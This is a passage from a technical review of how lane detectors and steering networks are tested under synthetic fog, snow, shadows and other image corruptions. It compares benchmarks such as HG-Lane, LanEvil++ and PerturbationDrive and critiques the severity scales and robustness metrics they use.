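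Their software library, PerturbationDrive, implements all 38, but their experiments used only 32. They rejected changes that could make the road unrecognisable or the correct driving command unclear. Rotation can turn the road upside down, shearing can push part of it out of the frame, and reflection duplicates it. They also rejected generative models, because CycleGAN, which translates images from one domain to another, works only on images like those it was trained on, and style transfer produces unrealistic colours and textures.

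Many of the remaining types do not imitate weather. One draws dotted lines at random across the image. A lane detector may detect these as lane markings, so a failure on them is a different finding from a failure in fog.

Lambertenghi and colleagues set the strength of each type of degradation by eye. They increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, took the strength just below that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five uniform steps. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. Three assessors independently looked for the point at which a person could no longer confidently tell what driving action to take, and their agreement determined the final threshold.

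This method makes level 5 meaningful by tying it to the limit of what a human driver could use. However, the assessors watched each scene get gradually worse, so they already knew where the road went. They may have accepted images that a driver seeing them for the first time could not use. The steps are also uniform only in the formula's parameter, so the difficulty may rise unevenly from level to level.

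The 2026 version of PerturbationDrive adds moving weather effects. It overlays green-screen video of rain, snow or smoke on the camera frames, and it can simulate droplets that stick to the lens and slide down. Formulas made for single images draw new random flakes in every frame, so the snow flickers unnaturally in video. The moving effects persist from frame to frame, which suits them to tests with a moving vehicle. Their five levels run from 20% to 100% opacity, so level 5 does not mark the limit of human understanding as it does for the still corruptions.

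### Fog that thickens with distance

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The standard model, which *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) applied to street scenes to create the Foggy Cityscapes dataset, is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

Here $J$ is the clear image, $A$ is the brightness of the fog (the atmospheric light), and $d$ is the distance from the camera to the point shown in the pixel. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets the fog's density. The term $A(1-t)$ is daylight that the fog scatters into the camera.

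Take a marking with brightness 200 on a road with brightness 80, in fog with $A = 220$ and β = 0.03 per metre. At 50 metres, $t = e^{-1.5} = 0.22$. The marking becomes 200 × 0.22 + 220 × 0.78, or about 216 without rounding $t$, and the road becomes about 189. Both are now bright grey, and the original difference of 120 has shrunk to 27. The added light is the same for both and cancels out, so the contrast at any distance is simply

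$$\Delta I = 120\, e^{-0.03\,d}.$$

A uniform overlay, such as the one Mammen and colleagues use, mixes fog into every part of the image in the same proportion, apart from random patches. In the table below, the overlay's strength is set to match the depth-based fog at 20 metres.

| Distance | Transmission $t$ | Contrast in depth-based fog | Contrast under a uniform overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.74 | 89 | 66 |
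| 20 m | 0.55 | 66 | 66 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 27 | 66 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 6 | 66 |

The overlay is too harsh near the car and far too mild in the distance. At 100 metres it leaves eleven times as much contrast as the depth-based fog. A bend first becomes visible in the distance, so a detector could pass the overlay test and still miss the bend in real fog. A network that steers mainly by the markings just ahead of the car might instead do worse under the overlay than in real fog.

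Another advantage of this model is that β determines visibility, which meteorologists define as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. Setting $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ gives $V = 2.996/\beta$, so our example has a visibility of 100 metres. By the usual definition, fog means a visibility under 1 kilometre, or β above 0.003 per metre.

The model is hard to apply mainly because it requires a distance for every pixel, and lane datasets such as CULane contain only photographs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Real-Time Lane Detection Method with Fog-Enhanced Feature Fusion*, made foggy versions of CULane and TuSimple by estimating depth with a neural network. The amount of fog at each pixel depends only on the product $\beta d$, so if the network places a stretch of road 20% too far away, that stretch gets 20% denser fog. *SynFog* (2024) notes that poor depth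 maps leave holes and sudden jumps in the fog of Foggy Cityscapes.

Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, identify two more faults in earlier methods. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, has a limited range, so fog based on it can leave distant parts of the scene free of fog. Crude estimates of $A$ can also tint the fog blue or green. Their method, Clear2Fog, estimates depth from the photograph and limits the colour of $A$ using over 2,000 real foggy images. In 440 paired comparisons, people preferred its images to those of an established method 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the fog looks better, but it does not show that lane detectors respond to it as they do to real fog.

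Even with perfect depth, the basic formula describes only uniform fog in daylight. Some researchers vary β with random noise to create banks of fog. At night, headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly, which a single value of $A$ cannot reproduce.

### Simulated roads

A driving simulator provides the exact distance to every point. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) added fog to computer-generated street scenes with complete depth and found the result far more realistic than Foggy Cityscapes. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, did the same on a larger scale with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They recorded 666 scenes (132,996 frames), half by day and half by night. Each frame has a clear version and three foggy ones, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres, and the traffic and labels are identical in all four.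 Only vehicles are labelled, so testing lane detectors would require adding lane labels, which the simulator's map makes fairly easy.

Simulators can also change the road itself. ImageNet-C's snow formula whitens the image and adds flakes, but it doesn't cover the asphalt. For *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) built a CARLA map of German rural roads with an adjustable layer of snow. The dataset has 20,000 summer frames and 20,000 frames at each of three levels of snow cover. At the low level, the markings are still visible on a wet road. At the medium level, the snow has tyre tracks and covers parts of the edge markings. At the high level, it hides both the markings and the asphalt.

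Even a simulator's clear images differ from photographs, so a network trained on real roads may lose accuracy in a simulator even in clear weather. A tester therefore has to compare its score in simulated snow with its score on clear simulated roads, not with its score on CULane. Simulators also offer only the conditions that someone has programmed, and adding new ones takes considerable work.

### How HG-Lane redraws real photographs

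Generative models start from a real road scene and can change its weather without a depth map or a simulated world. The main example for lane detection is HG-Lane, by Zhao and colleagues. It uses diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. The danger is that a model free to redraw the scene may also redraw the lanes, so most of the method is about keeping them in place. It has four steps:

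1. Build a control map, a black-and-white sketch of what must stay where it is. It combines the lane labels $A$, a mask $M$ of pixels whose colour matches lane paint, and the edges $E$ found by the Canny method, a standard edge detector: $C = (A \odot M) \oplus E$. The symbol $\odot$ keeps a label pixel only where the colour matches, so a dashed line stays dashed even though its label is continuous. The symbol $\oplus$ then adds the edges.
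2. Convert the photograph and the control map to a compressed form, add noise to the photograph, and remove it again in 30 steps. A text prompt describes the weather, and a ControlNet, an add-on network that makes a diffusion model follow a sketch, holds the result to the control map.
3. For night and dusk only, run a second round with a ControlNet based on InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to instructions. It corrects the lighting and overall tone. Snow, rain and fog skip this step because Zhao and colleagues found the first round realistic enough.
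4. Convert the result back to an ordinary image and reuse the original lane labels.

All the networks are ready-made and need no further training. Zhao and colleagues took 5,000 frames from CULane's normal category and generated 5,000 images for each of the five conditions. With the originals, this gives 30,000 images. Each condition has 3,500 images for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

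The order of the steps mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained CLRNet on images from different versions of the pipeline, the full version gave an F1@50 of 88.49. Leaving the lane labels out of the control map lowered it to 86.81, and swapping the two rounds lowered it to 62.56. The lane markings were often no longer visible in the images from the swapped version.

Twenty people rated the realism of HG-Lane's images at 4.15 out of 5 on average, against 3.75 for CycleGAN's. However, each condition comes at a single, unmeasured strength. The visibility in metres that the fog corresponds to is unknown, so the images cannot be used to find the fog density at which a detector begins to fail.

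The model also redraws the whole picture, including parts that the weather would not affect, so a lower score on the snowy version may come partly from flaws in the redrawing. A tester could estimate how much by having the model redraw the same frames in clear weather and scoring the network on those too.

Choosing among generated images can also make a test set too easy. Zhao and colleagues suggest generating several versions of an image and using measures such as F1@50 to select the best. This is reasonable for training images, but in a test set it would favour images in which a detector can already find the lanes.

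### Checking that the labels still hold

All these methods reuse the original label or take one from a simulator's map, and a score is meaningless if the label no longer matches the image. Even simple formulas can cause a mismatch. ImageNet-C, for example, includes an elastic distortion that stretches and shifts parts of the picture. A classification label such as "dog" is still correct after this distortion, but lane markings move away from their labelled positions. In YAMLE's code, level 1 can move the corners of a reference triangle by 10% of the image size, or 22 pixels in a 224-pixel image. A sideways shift of just over 10 pixels is enough to fail F1@50, so a perfect detector could lose points for reporting the marking's new position correctly. The tester has to apply the same distortion to the label or leave this corruption out.

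Generative models can move the lane in less predictable ways. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion models sometimes widened the road, added a junction or turned a straight road to the left. They built an automatic check that uses a segmentation network to mark the road in the original and generated images, and discards the generated image if the two road areas differ too much. Between 52% and 99% of the images were valid, depending on the method.

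The best results came from inpainting, which leaves the road pixels unchanged and redraws only the surroundings. This keeps the label valid, but no snow or fog covers the markings. The images therefore test whether a network depends on the background, but barely test whether it can find faded paint. The check compares only the area of the road, so it would not detect a marking that a model had moved half a metre within the same road.

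The evidence that HG-Lane kept the markings in place is indirect. CLRNet could hardly have reached 88.49 on the generated images if their markings were often far from the labels. But F1@50 tolerates shifts of up to 10 pixels, and a network can partly infer the lanes from the rest of the scene. Zhao and colleagues say that preserving the labels may introduce some "location bias". Looking at a random sample of images with the labels drawn on top is a simple additional check.

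A label can also be correctly placed on a marking that is no longer visible in the image. In FogDrive's densest fog (β = 0.06 per metre), a marking with 120 levels of contrast falls below a single grey level at about 80 metres. Beyond that distance, an ordinary image file holds practically no trace of the marking, but a label made in clear weather still includes it. In SnowyLane's high-snow images, the labels include markings that are completely buried.

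Whether such labels are fair depends on what the test is for. Drivers on snowy roads still have to keep to their lane, and they infer its position from roadside posts, trees or tracks. After training on SnowyLane's snowy images, SCNN scored 0.85 in TuSimple-style accuracy on scenes with buried markings and no posts, so the scenes contain usable cues. If the test is meant to measure whether a detector can detect paint, the labels should stop where the paint disappears.

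In both cases it helps to know how well people can interpret the same images. PerturbationDrive's assessors judged whether they could choose a driving action. A stricter check would be to show the degraded images to people who have never seen the clean ones, ask them to mark the lane, and compare their marks with the label. If they cannot find the lane either, a network's failure is unsurprising, but a vehicle on that road would still need to respond safely.

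### Why severity levels are not comparable

Each benchmark defines its own severity levels, so levels from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Most fog levels can be converted to a common measure, the share of a lane marking's original contrast that remains at 50 metres.

| Source | Range of strengths | Weakest fog | Strongest fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, levels 1 to 5 | $c$ = 1.5 to 3 | 40% | 25% |
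| Mammen and colleagues | opacity 0.4 to 0.8 | 60% | 20% |
| SynFog | visibility 600 to 150 m | 78% | 37% |
| FogDrive | visibility 165 to 50 m | 41% | 5% |
| FoggyCULane | β = 2 to 8, no unit | unknown | unknown |

SynFog's strongest fog, labelled "dense", is about as strong as the fog FogDrive labels "light". A detector that copes with dense fog in SynFog has therefore handled only the equivalent of FogDrive's easiest level. The figures for ImageNet-C and for Mammen and colleagues apply at every distance, so they match the depth-based figures only at 50 metres.

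The β values in FoggyCULane, the foggy version of CULane by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, can't be converted to visibility in metres. If they were per metre, the lightest fog would have a visibility of 1.5 metres, so the depth must be on some other scale.

The same level of the same corruption can differ in strength. In YAMLE's code, level 5 Gaussian noise has σ = 0.10 for images up to 32 pixels wide, which is weaker than level 2 for large images (0.12). *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) uses levels 1, 3 and 5 of a standard image library's fog for its easy, medium and hard settings, and adds a grey mask of 10%, 30% or 50%. Its hard fog is therefore heavier than the library's level 5 fog alone.

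Steps within one scale are also unequal. If β rises in equal steps from 0.01 to 0.05 per metre, our marking's contrast at 50 metres falls from 73 to 44, 27, 16 and 10 grey levels. The first step removes 29 grey levels and the last only 6. An average over five severity levels therefore depends heavily on where the designer placed them, and the same detector can have very different averages on two benchmarks.

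Testers can avoid much of this confusion by reporting measurable quantities next to the level, such as visibility in metres, σ in grey levels, or blur length in pixels together with the image size. Lane labels give the position of each marking, so testers can also measure the effect of any corruption more directly by comparing the brightness of the marking with that of the road beside it, at several distances, before and after the degradation.

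## Measuring the loss on lane detectors

A tester measures how much a degradation harms a lane detector's performance by scoring the detector on clean and degraded images and comparing the results. A fair comparison needs a matched clean control, meaning the undegraded versions of the same images, scored with the same metric. Even then, the loss can look mild or severe depending on how the tester summarises the results.

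### Ways to summarise a drop

Take two hypothetical detectors, tested on clean images and at five levels of fog.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 90 | 80 |
| Fog, levels 1 to 5 | 85, 80, 75, 65, 20 | 75, 70, 65, 60, 55 |
| Mean score in fog | 65 | 65 |
| Mean drop in points | 25 | 15 |
| Share of clean score kept | 72% | 81% |
| Worst score | 20 | 55 |

The two detectors have the same mean score in fog. A scores higher at levels 1 to 4, so a driver would be better off with A in most fog, even though B looks more robust because it loses fewer points, keeps a larger share of its clean score and has a higher worst score.

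*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), which applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to object detectors, has formulas for two of these summaries. Let $P_{c,s}$ be the score under corruption $c$ at severity level $s$, with $N_c$ corruptions and $N_s$ levels. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the relative performance under corruption (rPC) are

$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{s} P_{c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_\text{clean}}.$$

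The benchmark requires the drop in points, the relative figure and the clean score, which is sensible because each can mislead without the others. The drop in points favors weak detectors, since a detector with a clean score of 30 cannot lose 40 points. The relative figure can favor them too. A detector that scores 30 on clean images and 27 in fog keeps 90% of its score but detects lanes poorly in both conditions.

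Averaging over severity levels hides a collapse like A's at level 5. Reporting only the worst level makes the result depend on how extreme the benchmark's designer made that level. Publishing the score at every level is better. If a single number is necessary, the tester can take it at the limit of the operational design domain, the conditions in which the driving system is designed to work. For a system that must switch off when visibility falls below 100 metres, the score at 100 metres matters more than a mean that includes the score at 50 metres.

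The measured loss also depends on the matching threshold. If fog increases the error of every predicted line from 3 pixels to 8, F1@50 stays at 100 but F1@75 falls from 100 to 0.

The choice of threshold can greatly change how two detectors compare. On FoggyLane, a set of 1,423 real foggy images from Zhang, Ma and colleagues, CLRNet and a newer detector, PolarRCNN, had almost equal F1@50 scores, 91.56 and 91.07. With a threshold of 0.85, which allows a vertical marking to be only 2.4 pixels off, CLRNet scored 30.20 and PolarRCNN 14.74, a clear difference for anyone who needs precise positions.

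F1 also does not show whether a detector misses lanes or reports false ones. Suppose a foggy frame has four labelled lanes. A detector that finds two of them and reports nothing else has an F1 of 0.67, and so does one that finds all four but also reports four that do not exist. The first could leave a lane-keeping system without a line to follow, and the second could give it a wrong one. Precision and recall distinguish the two cases, so a tester should report both for each condition.

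### CLRNet in generated weather

HG-Lane, the set of CULane photographs that a diffusion model redrew in other weather and light, provides one of the few direct measurements of the loss for a modern lane detector. Zhao and colleagues trained a small version of CLRNet twice on normal images only, once with 4,000 images and once with six times as many, and tested both networks on 1,000 images per condition. The normal and generated test images come from the same pool of CULane frames, so the score on normal images is a reasonable baseline. Scores below are F1@50 unless marked otherwise.

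| Test images | 4,000 normal images | 24,000 normal images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.01 | 87.28 | +4.27 |
| Dusk | 79.95 | 75.62 | −4.33 |
| Rain | 70.34 | 71.48 | +1.14 |
| Night | 70.09 | 62.67 | −7.42 |
| Fog | 58.54 | 58.31 | −0.23 |
| Snow | 46.08 | 51.79 | +5.71 |
| Mean of the five degraded conditions | 65.00 | 63.97 | −1.03 |
| All images together | 68.74 | 68.89 | +0.15 |
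| All images together, F1@75 | 46.39 | 50.87 | +4.48 |

When CLRNet is trained on 4,000 images, its score falls by 37 points in snow, or 44% of its normal score. It falls by 24 points in fog, about 13 each in rain and at night, and only 3 at dusk. A CLRNet trained on CULane did even worse on small sets of real photographs, scoring 35 in snow and 50 in fog.

The larger training set raised the normal score by more than four points but did not improve the fog score, and it lowered the night score. The loss grew from 24 to 29 points in fog and from 13 to 25 at night. A developer who tested only on normal images would have seen a clear improvement. The linear trends that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers would predict some gain in every condition, but only snow shows a substantial one.

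The choice between the two networks depends on whether they are compared by mean score or worst score. The network trained on fewer images has the higher mean over the five degraded conditions, 65.0 against 64.0. Both networks score lowest in snow, where the network trained on more images has the higher score, 51.8 against 46.1.

F1@75, however, rose by 4.5 points over all images. Normal images are only a sixth of the test, so if only they had improved, their F1@75 would have had to rise by around 27 points, which is implausible next to a gain of 4 points in F1@50. The extra images therefore probably made the lines more precise in some of the degraded conditions too, even though the detector found hardly any more lanes overall.

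The individual rows are uncertain for several reasons. Zhao and colleagues report one result per training set, but networks that differ only in their random seed can behave quite differently on degraded images. The random choice of 1,000 test images can also move a score by about a point, so the changes in fog and rain are too small to interpret. The fall at night is too large to be explained by the choice of images, but a second training run might give a different figure. Both networks trained for 12 passes through their data, so the one with more images also had about six times as many training steps. Since CULane's frames come from video, some of the extra training frames may closely resemble test frames, which would inflate the gain on normal images.

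The experiment supports only a fairly modest conclusion. Six times as much clean data did not make this detector robust to generated fog, snow or darkness, and its largest remaining losses were far bigger than any of its gains.

### Tables that do not measure this loss

The same paper has a much larger table with results for more than a dozen detectors, all trained on HG-Lane's generated weather as well as on normal images. The table therefore doesn't measure how well a detector trained only on normal images performs in snow. In that table, CLRNet scores 91.6 on normal images and 84.9 in snow, a loss of about 7 points. The comparable loss after training only on normal images is 35 points.

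The results for FoggyCULane, the version of CULane with synthetic fog, have the same limitation. CLRNet scores 79.04 on it, compared with 80.47 on ordinary CULane. Zhang, Ma and colleagues appear to have retrained the detectors on foggy images, using the training settings for the original datasets. The small difference suggests that the fog left enough of the markings visible for a network trained on such images to find them. It does not measure how much fog would harm a network trained without foggy images.

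Readers can quickly check which images the detector trained on before looking at any score. If the training set included the degradation, the result belongs with methods for improving a network.

### Fourteen environmental illusions

Unlike fog and snow, which affect the whole image, environmental illusions are local patterns, such as shadows and tyre marks, that resemble or hide a lane marking. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 14 such illusions built in the CARLA simulator, and Zhang and colleagues expanded it in 2026 as LanEvil++.

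The illusions fall into four groups:

- Road damage: cracks, repaired strips, tyre marks and guard rails that a detector could mistake for a lane edge.
- Traffic obstruction: pedestrians, vehicles and bicycles that hide the markings.
- Shadow: the shadows of streetlights, fences, railings and overhead wires. Light passing between the bars of a railing can draw bright stripes on the road that look very much like paint.
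- Reflection: sunlight, streetlights and other vehicles reflecting off wet roads or bodywork.

The benchmark has 94 simulated scenes and five severity levels for each illusion. It includes each illusion's scene with and without the illusion, which is close to a matched clean control because the road and camera are the same. The test set has 14,251 images without an illusion and 36,041 with one. All detectors trained on 40,000 clean simulated images, so the change from real to simulated roads does not lower their scores.

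That precaution was necessary. A LaneATT model trained on TuSimple had an F1 of 96.77 on TuSimple but 48.34 on the LanEvil++ test set. Fine-tuning it on the clean simulated images raised the LanEvil++ score to 62.92, so at least 14.6 of the 48.4 lost points were due to the simulated roads and not the illusions.

Across seven detectors, the illusions lowered accuracy by an average of 5.27 points and F1 by 10.49. F1 fell about twice as far because both metrics follow TuSimple's rules, which count a lane as found only if 85% of its points are correct. If a shadow reduces the correct points on a lane from 90% to 80%, accuracy for that lane falls by 10 points, but the whole lane counts as missed in F1.

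The choice of metric even changes which illusion is worst. Zhang and colleagues single out shadows, which have the largest effect on accuracy.

| Group of illusions | Average drop in accuracy | Average drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic obstruction | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Reflections lower F1 slightly more than shadows do, so the order of these two groups is uncertain, but both clearly do more harm than road damage. Accuracy fell even further on 1,400 real photographs, by 7 to 14 points depending on the group. The driver-assistance system OpenPilot also left its lane in simulated versions of some of these scenes.

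### What the averages in LanEvil hide

The average losses are much smaller than those at the highest severity. In the 2024 version, level 1 illusions lowered accuracy by 2.61 points and F1 by 7.06, while level 5 illusions lowered them by 19.12 and 34.10. The 2026 figures are nearly the same. A detector with a reported average F1 loss of about 10 points could therefore lose about 34 points at level 5.

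This average can't give equal weight to the five levels. Losses grow with severity, so levels 1 to 4 must each cost at least 7.06 points of F1. The smallest possible average over five equally weighted levels is then

$$\frac{4 \times 7.06 + 34.10}{5} = 12.5,$$

but the reported average was 10.70. Level 5 must have counted for at most about 13% of the average, instead of 20%. The likely reason is that the illusions have different numbers of scenes, so some levels have fewer images. Anyone quoting the average loss should quote the level 5 loss with it.

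The groups also differ in size. Reflections make up 17,000 of the 36,041 images with an illusion, and road damage only 2,600. The published averages for the five detectors from 2024 are close to averages over images, so reflections affect them most. The averages for LaneFormer and CLRNet, which the 2026 version added, are plain means of the four groups, so they are hard to compare with the other five. The following table gives each group equal weight for all seven detectors, which lowers the average loss to 4.9 points of accuracy and 9.3 points of F1.

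| Detector | F1 without illusions | F1 with illusions | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneFormer | 86.1 | 75.7 | 10.4 | 12% |
| GANet | 84.3 | 72.0 | 12.3 | 15% |
| CLRNet | 83.9 | 73.9 | 10.0 | 12% |
| LaneATT | 54.5 | 45.6 | 9.0 | 16% |
| SCNN | 49.9 | 40.5 | 9.4 | 19% |
| BezierLaneNet | 46.9 | 39.7 | 7.2 | 15% |
| UFLD | 30.9 | 23.9 | 7.0 | 23% |

UFLD loses the fewest points but the largest share of its score. Its small point loss doesn't make it the most robust detector here, since it finds few lanes even without illusions. GANet loses the most points but still does far better with illusions than LaneATT does without them.

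In the 2024 comparison of five detectors, GANet lost the most accuracy (7.53 points) but still ranked first by 7 points. That lead depended on which detectors it was compared with. In the table above, LaneFormer beats GANet with and without illusions, and CLRNet overtakes it when illusions are present. In the obstruction, shadow and reflection scenes, GANet's clean F1 is slightly higher than CLRNet's, by at most 1.3 points, but its F1 is lower when the illusion appears. A tester choosing between these two by their clean scores would therefore have picked the one that does worse under these illusions.

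The ranking of all seven detectors is much more stable. The three with clean scores above 80 are far ahead of the other four in both columns. Classifiers and object detectors show the same pattern.

Most of the benchmark shows one illusion at a time. In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues combined illusions from two different groups, with 100 images for each of the six combinations. GANet's accuracy fell by 8.9 points on average, compared with about 7.5 for single illusions. Shadow and reflection together lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, slightly less than either did alone in the main test. The scenes and probably the severities differed between the two tests, so this result does not mean that a second illusion helps. The experiment is too small to predict what happens on a wet road with fence shadows and tyre marks.

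### Vision-language driving models lose little on a different test

The second test in LanEvil++ uses vision-language driving models, which answer written questions about video in text. The four models were DriveLM, Dolphins and two versions of OmniDrive. Each clip has six frames, and the questions are the same with and without the illusion.

The models' average GPT score fell by only 2.03 points, from about 80. ChatGPT assigns this score by rating how well the meaning of a model's answer agrees with a reference answer. The language score, which compares the wording and fluency of the answers, fell by 0.75 points, from about 28.

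These models do not necessarily find lanes more reliably than lane detectors do, because lane recognition is only one of the six types of question. The others cover the scene in general, the objects in it, how those objects behave, why they move as they do, and what the car should do next. A model could mistake a tyre mark for the edge of its lane and still answer correctly that the road is dry and the car ahead is braking. It could also answer correctly that there are two lanes without locating any marking to within 20 pixels.

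The results for individual illusions support this reading. Shadows, which badly affected lane detectors, lowered the GPT score by less than a point for every model. Traffic obstruction lowered it by 1.5 to 4.2 points, perhaps because pedestrians and vehicles change the right answer to many of the questions. At level 5 the average loss was 9.11 points, so severe illusions do affect the models' answers.

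Zhang and colleagues describe the clips as only a test set, but they also report fine-tuning the models on LanEvil++. If the models had trained on some of the test scenes, the measured losses would be too small.

### Networks trained on clear roads and tested in snow

HG-Lane and LanEvil++ both use artificial images. *Analyzing Performance Effects of Neural Networks Applied to Lane Recognition* (Ortegon-Sarmiento, Kelouwani and colleagues, 2022) instead tests networks on images of roads in Quebec, taken by a camera on the bonnet of a car. It adapts six standard image-recognition networks to output the horizontal and vertical positions of seven points on each side of the car's own lane. The networks trained on 2,450 images of American highways from TuSimple, and the test used 100 images for each difficult condition.

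| Condition | Mean accuracy of six networks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Normal daytime (TuSimple) | 88.7% | |
| Day, light snow | 64.8% | 23.9 |
| Day, moderate snow | 62.6% | 26.1 |
| Night, no snow | 48.6% | 40.1 |
| Partly hidden lanes | 32.8% | 56.0 |
| Night, snow | 14.0% | 74.7 |

The paper's abstract gives a 75.2% drop in accuracy on snowy nights, close to the 74.7 points in the table, and a 301.1% rise in root-mean-square error. The drop in accuracy is in percentage points and equals 84% of the daytime score, while the rise in error is relative, from about 20 pixels to 81.

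These drops overstate the effect of weather and darkness, because the test has no normal daytime images from the Quebec camera and roads. Comparing conditions from the same camera avoids part of this problem. At night, accuracy was 48.6% without snow and 14.0% with it. This 35-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of snow at night, although the roads may still differ. By day, accuracy fell by only about 2 points from light to moderate snow.

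NASNet scored highest of the six networks on normal images but lowest at night, 12 points behind the best network, and on partly hidden lanes, 16 points behind. ResNet-18 was fourth on normal images but first in four of the five difficult conditions. With 100 images per condition, most of the differences between networks could be chance, but NASNet's deficits are larger. This is another case in which the top score on normal images was a poor guide to performance in difficult conditions.

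In the images of failures in snow, the networks often followed the edges of snow and ice instead of the painted lines. On partly hidden lanes, they followed shadows and damaged pavement. Their predicted lines usually still had the shape of a lane, but this was no evidence that they had found the markings, because these networks, unlike most lane detectors, always output two lines.

### Networks that build lane maps

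The related task of map construction has a much more systematic benchmark. Map-construction networks combine images from several cameras around a vehicle and draw the surrounding lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings as seen from above. Hao, Wei and colleagues tested eight camera-only networks of this kind in *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024).

The benchmark applies eight corruptions, each at three severity levels, to the validation images of the nuScenes driving dataset. Four imitate weather and light (snow, fog, very bright and very dark images), two imitate image faults (motion blur and a reduced number of colours), and two remove whole images to imitate a crashed camera or missing frames. The clean score comes from the same validation set, so this benchmark has the matched control that the Quebec test lacked.

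Its main summary is the resilience rate, which is the relative performance described above under another name. For corruption $i$ at severity level $l$,

$$RR_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3} \text{mAP}_{i,l}}{3 \times \text{mAP}_\text{clean}},$$

and the mean over the eight corruptions is the mRR. Multiplying it by the clean score gives the mean score on corrupted images, which is in the last column below.

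| Network | Clean mAP | mRR | Mean mAP under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIMap | 65.5 | 56.6% | 37.1 |
| StreamMapNet | 63.4 | 54.4% | 34.5 |
| MapTRv2 | 61.5 | 51.4% | 31.6 |
| BeMapNet | 59.8 | 50.3% | 30.1 |
| PivotNet | 57.4 | 45.2% | 25.9 |
| MapTR | 50.3 | 49.3% | 24.8 |
| VectorMapNet | 40.9 | 40.6% | 16.6 |
| HDMapNet | 23.0 | 43.3% | 10.0 |

All eight networks rank in the same order on clean and corrupted images, but corruption lowers their scores by between 43% and 59%. Clean scores were therefore enough to choose the best network here, but they greatly overstated how well it would perform on corrupted images. The gaps between networks also changed, with PivotNet's 7-point lead over MapTR almost disappearing.

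Snow lowered scores the most, which Hao and colleagues attribute to it covering the road. Missing frames and crashed cameras were also difficult for every network. In a separate comparison, a version of StreamMapNet that used earlier frames kept 55.5% of its clean score, while a version that didn't use them kept 47.1%.

Clean scores were a much worse guide for networks that combine cameras with lidar. HIMap's combined version had a clean score of 74.3, compared with 62.5 for MapTR's. When every camera image was black but the lidar was intact, HIMap fell to 5.4 and MapTR to 22.5. HIMap apparently depended so heavily on the cameras that it could make little use of the lidar alone.

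Hao and colleagues also report a corruption error, which compares a network's errors with those of a baseline, here MapTR:

$$CE_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{mAP}_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-\text{mAP}^\text{base}_{i,l})}.$$

A value under 100% means fewer errors than the baseline. The measure improves with the score on corrupted images, whatever the clean score was, so it avoids making weak networks look robust. However, the published values do not fit the formula. HDMapNet's mean is 187.8%, but given MapTR's scores, even a network that finds nothing would get at most about 150%. The resilience rates are therefore safer to use.

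None of these numbers can be used in place of a lane detector's, because map networks use views in several directions, must place each line on the ground and not just in the image, and are scored with a different metric. The benchmark is more useful as an example of how to run such a test.

### Few tests use the full set of corruptions

The equivalent experiment for lane detectors would apply ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions to CULane or TuSimple and score several detectors trained on clean images. Published studies of this kind are very rare. Gamerdinger and colleagues noted in 2025 that robustness researchers pay less attention to lanes than to other objects, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that robustness benchmarks for lane detection are scarce.

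LanEvil++ contains one partial exception. Zhang and colleagues tested LaneATT under weather effects, blur, noise, changes of brightness and contrast, JPEG compression and sensor faults. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 88%, depending on the corruption. But the experiment compared methods of making the detector more robust, and these figures are for a detector already trained with their own method, so they can't be used to calculate how much accuracy an ordinary LaneATT model loses.

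There is no good basis yet for general claims such as "motion blur lowers lane detectors' scores by 20 points", and a tester who needs such a figure will usually have to measure it. Computing time is not a serious obstacle. ImageNet-C has 14 corruptions apart from elastic distortion, which makes the lane labels inaccurate. At five levels each, they give 70 degraded versions of each image, or about 2.4 million images for CULane's test set. At the 250 images per second that Tabelini and colleagues measured for their lightest LaneATT model, running the detector on all of them would take less than three hours. TuSimple's smaller test set would take about 13 minutes.

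## Measuring the loss on a lane-following network

A lane-following network outputs one or two numbers, so testers can calculate its error on a degraded image by simple subtraction, without matching lanes. They can still make mistakes when they compare that error with the network's score on clean images. Pasandideh and Rettberg (2026), in *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems*, reported that degraded images raised a small robot's error by up to 99%. Other figures in the paper suggest that the true rise was less than half that.

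### DeepTest and testing without new labels

Tests of this kind go back to *DeepTest* (2017), in which Tian, Jana and colleagues added synthetic fog, rain, blur and other changes to road images. They ran the images through three steering networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a competition held by the online school Udacity.

Nobody had labelled the new images with correct steering angles, so DeepTest uses metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between a program's outputs instead of comparing each output with a known answer. *DeepRoad* (2018), which later applied the same method to driving networks, gives the example of a program that calculates sines. A tester can check that sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*) without knowing the sine of any angle.

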